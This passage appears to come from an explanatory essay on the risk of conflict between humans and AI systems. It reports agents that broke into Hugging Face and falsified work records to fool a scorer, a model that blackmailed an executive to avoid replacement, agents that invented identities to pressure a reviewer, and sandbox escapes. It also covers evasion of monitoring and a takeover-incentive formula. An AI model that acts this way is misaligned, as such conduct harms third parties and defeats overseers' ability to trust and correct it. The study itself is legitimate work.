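None of the motives in the table is hostility to humans or revenge on them. The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the records of their work to fool the automatic scorer, but seldom reasoned about hiding from people. The victim, Hugging Face, took a similar view. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, an employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

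The end of the attack was also a crude test of whether the agents would retaliate. When Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July, one decided to wait, another assumed that the service was overloaded, and a third told the others that a login no longer worked. None of these reactions was a counter-attack. But the main coordinators had stopped running a day earlier, for reasons the investigators could not discover, so we can infer little about what the whole group would have done.

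The investigation was not designed to detect hatred. Its seven agreed questions covered the agents' reasoning, concealment and collaboration, but not whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, read most of the records, and the investigators warn that it made mistakes and may have described the agents too favorably. The investigators also did not examine the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

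Even if every agent was classified correctly, finding no hostile agents in a random sample of 100 would not rule out that up to about 3% of the 700, or roughly 20, were hostile. Such a minority could matter if it gained control of the shared work, though nothing in the published findings suggests that it existed.

Tests that threaten a model come closer to showing a motive for fighting humans. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models worked for a fictional company and learned that an executive planned to replace them. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The motive is the fear of shutdown in Saklakov's model, but the test set one AI without allies against one invented person.

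### Deceiving real people

The Hugging Face agents mostly attacked machines, but *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes agents that tried to deceive people. AISI had run a hacking test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused to approve it.

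Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. The actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%) and 1 of the 35 with Sol (3%). The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left instructions and offers of collaboration that later agents found and used.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm and attributes the actions to the agents' persistence in trying to complete the task. Some had received faulty instructions that made the task look impossible without breaking the rules, but others misbehaved even when they could have solved it properly. AISI could not establish whether the agents knew they were dealing with real people. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", a name that suits an agent that does what it was asked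 by means nobody wanted.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters, and OpenAI had also turned off its usual safeguards. Both cases therefore show what such agents can do but are a poor guide to how often they misbehave in ordinary use.

Later incidents fit the same pattern. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026), a second-hand account in Russian, describes an October experiment in which a research company gave about 40 agents an impossible task and repeatedly told them never to give up. The agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that held the supposed answers. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI disclosed in November that an agent had written, but never run, programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. OpenAI suspected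 this was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions, but wasn't sure.

### Pauses and tighter limits

OpenAI was slow to react at first. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided they did not need to stop the test. On 5 July they took a compromised system offline. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way to reach each other and the internet. After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the internal model behind most of it, encrypted the model and kept it in storage. This shut down all its copies, including the few that had refused or held back.

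In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of them gained limited internet access. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to escape so that it could repair the weaknesses they found. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

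OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with internet access barred. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood also reported a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its public products, but METR and Redwood had not checked this.

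AISI acted faster, stopping its tests within an hour of the alert. It has since started tightening its network limits and building live monitoring. It is also adding checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way, which may matter more because impossible tasks contributed to both incidents.

### A spiral, a repair job or the start of reciprocity?

These events could look like the beginning of a spiral. Agents broke out, people tightened the limits, agents found another way out, and people tightened the limits again. Totschnig warned that attempts to control an AI might provoke the conflict they are meant to prevent.

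But in a spiral of retaliation, each side responds to what the other has done to it. Here only the humans did that, while the agents were responding to obstacles in their tasks. On 8 May, before any of these clampdowns, one of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of its environment because it couldn't open some files it needed for a spreadsheet.

Developers' controls and AI agents' evasion of them could still escalate even if the agents have no grievance. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that agents probed forbidden systems more often as one training run went on. If developers stop only the cheating they notice, training may favour cheating that goes undetected. Each improvement in monitoring could then produce agents that are better at avoiding it.

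False blame could also start a spiral. When Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and America's aviation regulator had technical failures in November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that an unnamed contact suspected superintelligence, though he also said he was 98% certain the failures weren't cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026), investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. This resembles the earlier example in which humans wrongly blame synthetics for a power cut, except that nobody retaliated.

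Ordinary safety engineering explains the human response better. The pauses were short, and OpenAI resumed training once it had made repairs. It did not try to make the agents suffer or to deter them with threats. It also found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to break into forbidden systems when they had the instructions and software it uses in its public products. If each agent decided independently, that reduction would turn 700 attackers into about seven. Seven could still do damage, but engineers can make a product safer this way without negotiating with the agents.

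The engineering view doesn't address whether the systems have interests. Some developers have started to allow for the possibility that they do. In August 2025 Anthropic let two of its models end persistently abusive conversations, while saying it was highly uncertain whether the models had any moral status. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the stored numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them, but did not promise to act on those preferences.

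When Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026, it kept the model available to paying users. It also gave the model a blog after Opus 3 expressed a wish, in an interview, to keep sharing its thoughts. This was a small concession, but it let a model's stated preference affect what happened to it.

Anthropic said it made these promises partly for safety, because some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Under Saklakov's formula, an AI with a 1% risk of permanent shutdown at each step would give up almost 49 steps of reward for a takeover. If shutdown instead meant storage, and the AI valued storage half as much as a secure future, it would give up only about 24. Promising storage might therefore reduce the incentive for a takeover, but only if the AI believes the promise and cares about being restored.

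It would be premature to call this reciprocity, since nobody has shown that any model behaves better because its maker promised to preserve it. Mythos 5, which took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, came from the company that had made these promises. The promises may still have helped, since nobody knows how the model would have behaved without them. But the company made them voluntarily and can withdraw them, whereas Salib and Goldstein propose enforceable rights.

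Epoch AI tried something closer to negotiation in October. According to AndreyEx, it opened a message line to its staff for the agents probing its website, and received 487 messages in three hours. Agents also impersonated staff during the incident, so a message line alone is not enough to establish trust. But it could let future agents report an impossible task before they try to cheat.

### What AI researchers expect

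The best-known survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues. In late 2023 they surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those they contacted. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. But 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones.

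The answers depended on the wording. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second question covers only some of the ways in which the first outcome could happen, so its median should have been no higher, but describing a cause seems to have made disaster easier to imagine.

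The sample is also biased, though the direction is unknown. Researchers who worry about extinction may be more willing to answer such a survey, but people who expect AI to be harmful may avoid the field. Expertise in building AI also doesn't give researchers a track record of predicting extinctions. The figures are best read as evidence that many people who know the technology take the danger seriously.

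### What the public believes

Public opinion could affect whether humans treat synthetics as equipment, enemies or possible partners. The *AI, Morality, and Sentience Survey*, by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, collected 3,500 responses from American adults in 2021 and 2023. It defined sentience as the capacity for positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering. In 2023, 20% of respondents said that some AI systems were already sentient, 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI, and 69% supported a ban on creating it.

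Those two positions are compatible, since someone might oppose creating sentient AI and still want to protect it if it existed. But nearly twice as many people supported the ban as supported rights, which would worry any synthetic that wanted to copy itself or create successors.

Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming got a much higher figure for belief in AI minds by asking a different question. For *Folk Psychological Attributions of Consciousness to Large Language Models* (2024), they asked 300 Americans to rate how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences, and 67% allowed at least some possibility. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because many people will admit a small chance without believing that a system is conscious.

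In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Noemi Dreksler and colleagues asked 582 AI researchers and 838 American adults the same questions. The median researcher gave a 25% chance that AI systems with subjective experience would exist by 2034, and the median member of the public gave 30%. In both groups, more people supported protecting the welfare of such systems than opposed it, but support was far weaker than for protecting animals or the environment. Most respondents in both groups also thought that such systems should treat others well and be accountable for their actions. Support was therefore stronger for giving AIs duties to others than for protecting AIs, which is hard to reconcile with the golden rule.

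Many people also see AI as a threat. In an April 2023 YouGov poll of more than 20,000 American adults, 46% were somewhat or very concerned about the possibility that AI would cause the end of the human race on Earth. But a person could reasonably be very concerned about this without expecting it to happen, for example if they thought the chance was 1%.

Almost all of this evidence on public opinion comes from the United States, and all of it predates the July attack. Opinion may have changed since, and it may be different in other countries, as Japanese and American players differed from each other in the experiments with artificial partners.

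### Why a forecast of catastrophe is not a forecast of war

None of these questions is about war. AI could cause extinction without one, for instance if a terrorist used it to design a disease. Humans might lose power peacefully, as in Mohseni's model, or a far superior AI might destroy them too quickly for the violence to count as a war. Humanity could also survive a terrible war, and even win it.

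The chance of war could therefore be lower or higher than the chance of catastrophe. If the chance of catastrophe is 5%, the researchers' median, and a fifth of those catastrophes would come through a war between humans and AIs, then the chance of a war that ends in catastrophe is 1%. The chance of any war between humans and AIs would also be 1% if every such war ended in catastrophe, but 10% if only one in ten did. Nobody knows either fraction, and the survey did not ask about them.

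Warnings from people in the industry need the same care. IBTimes UK quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in September that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents like those in the July attack could take over the entire internet. He was describing what such a swarm might be able to do, including damage that could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. But it might cause that damage while trying to pass a test, without regarding humans as an enemy.
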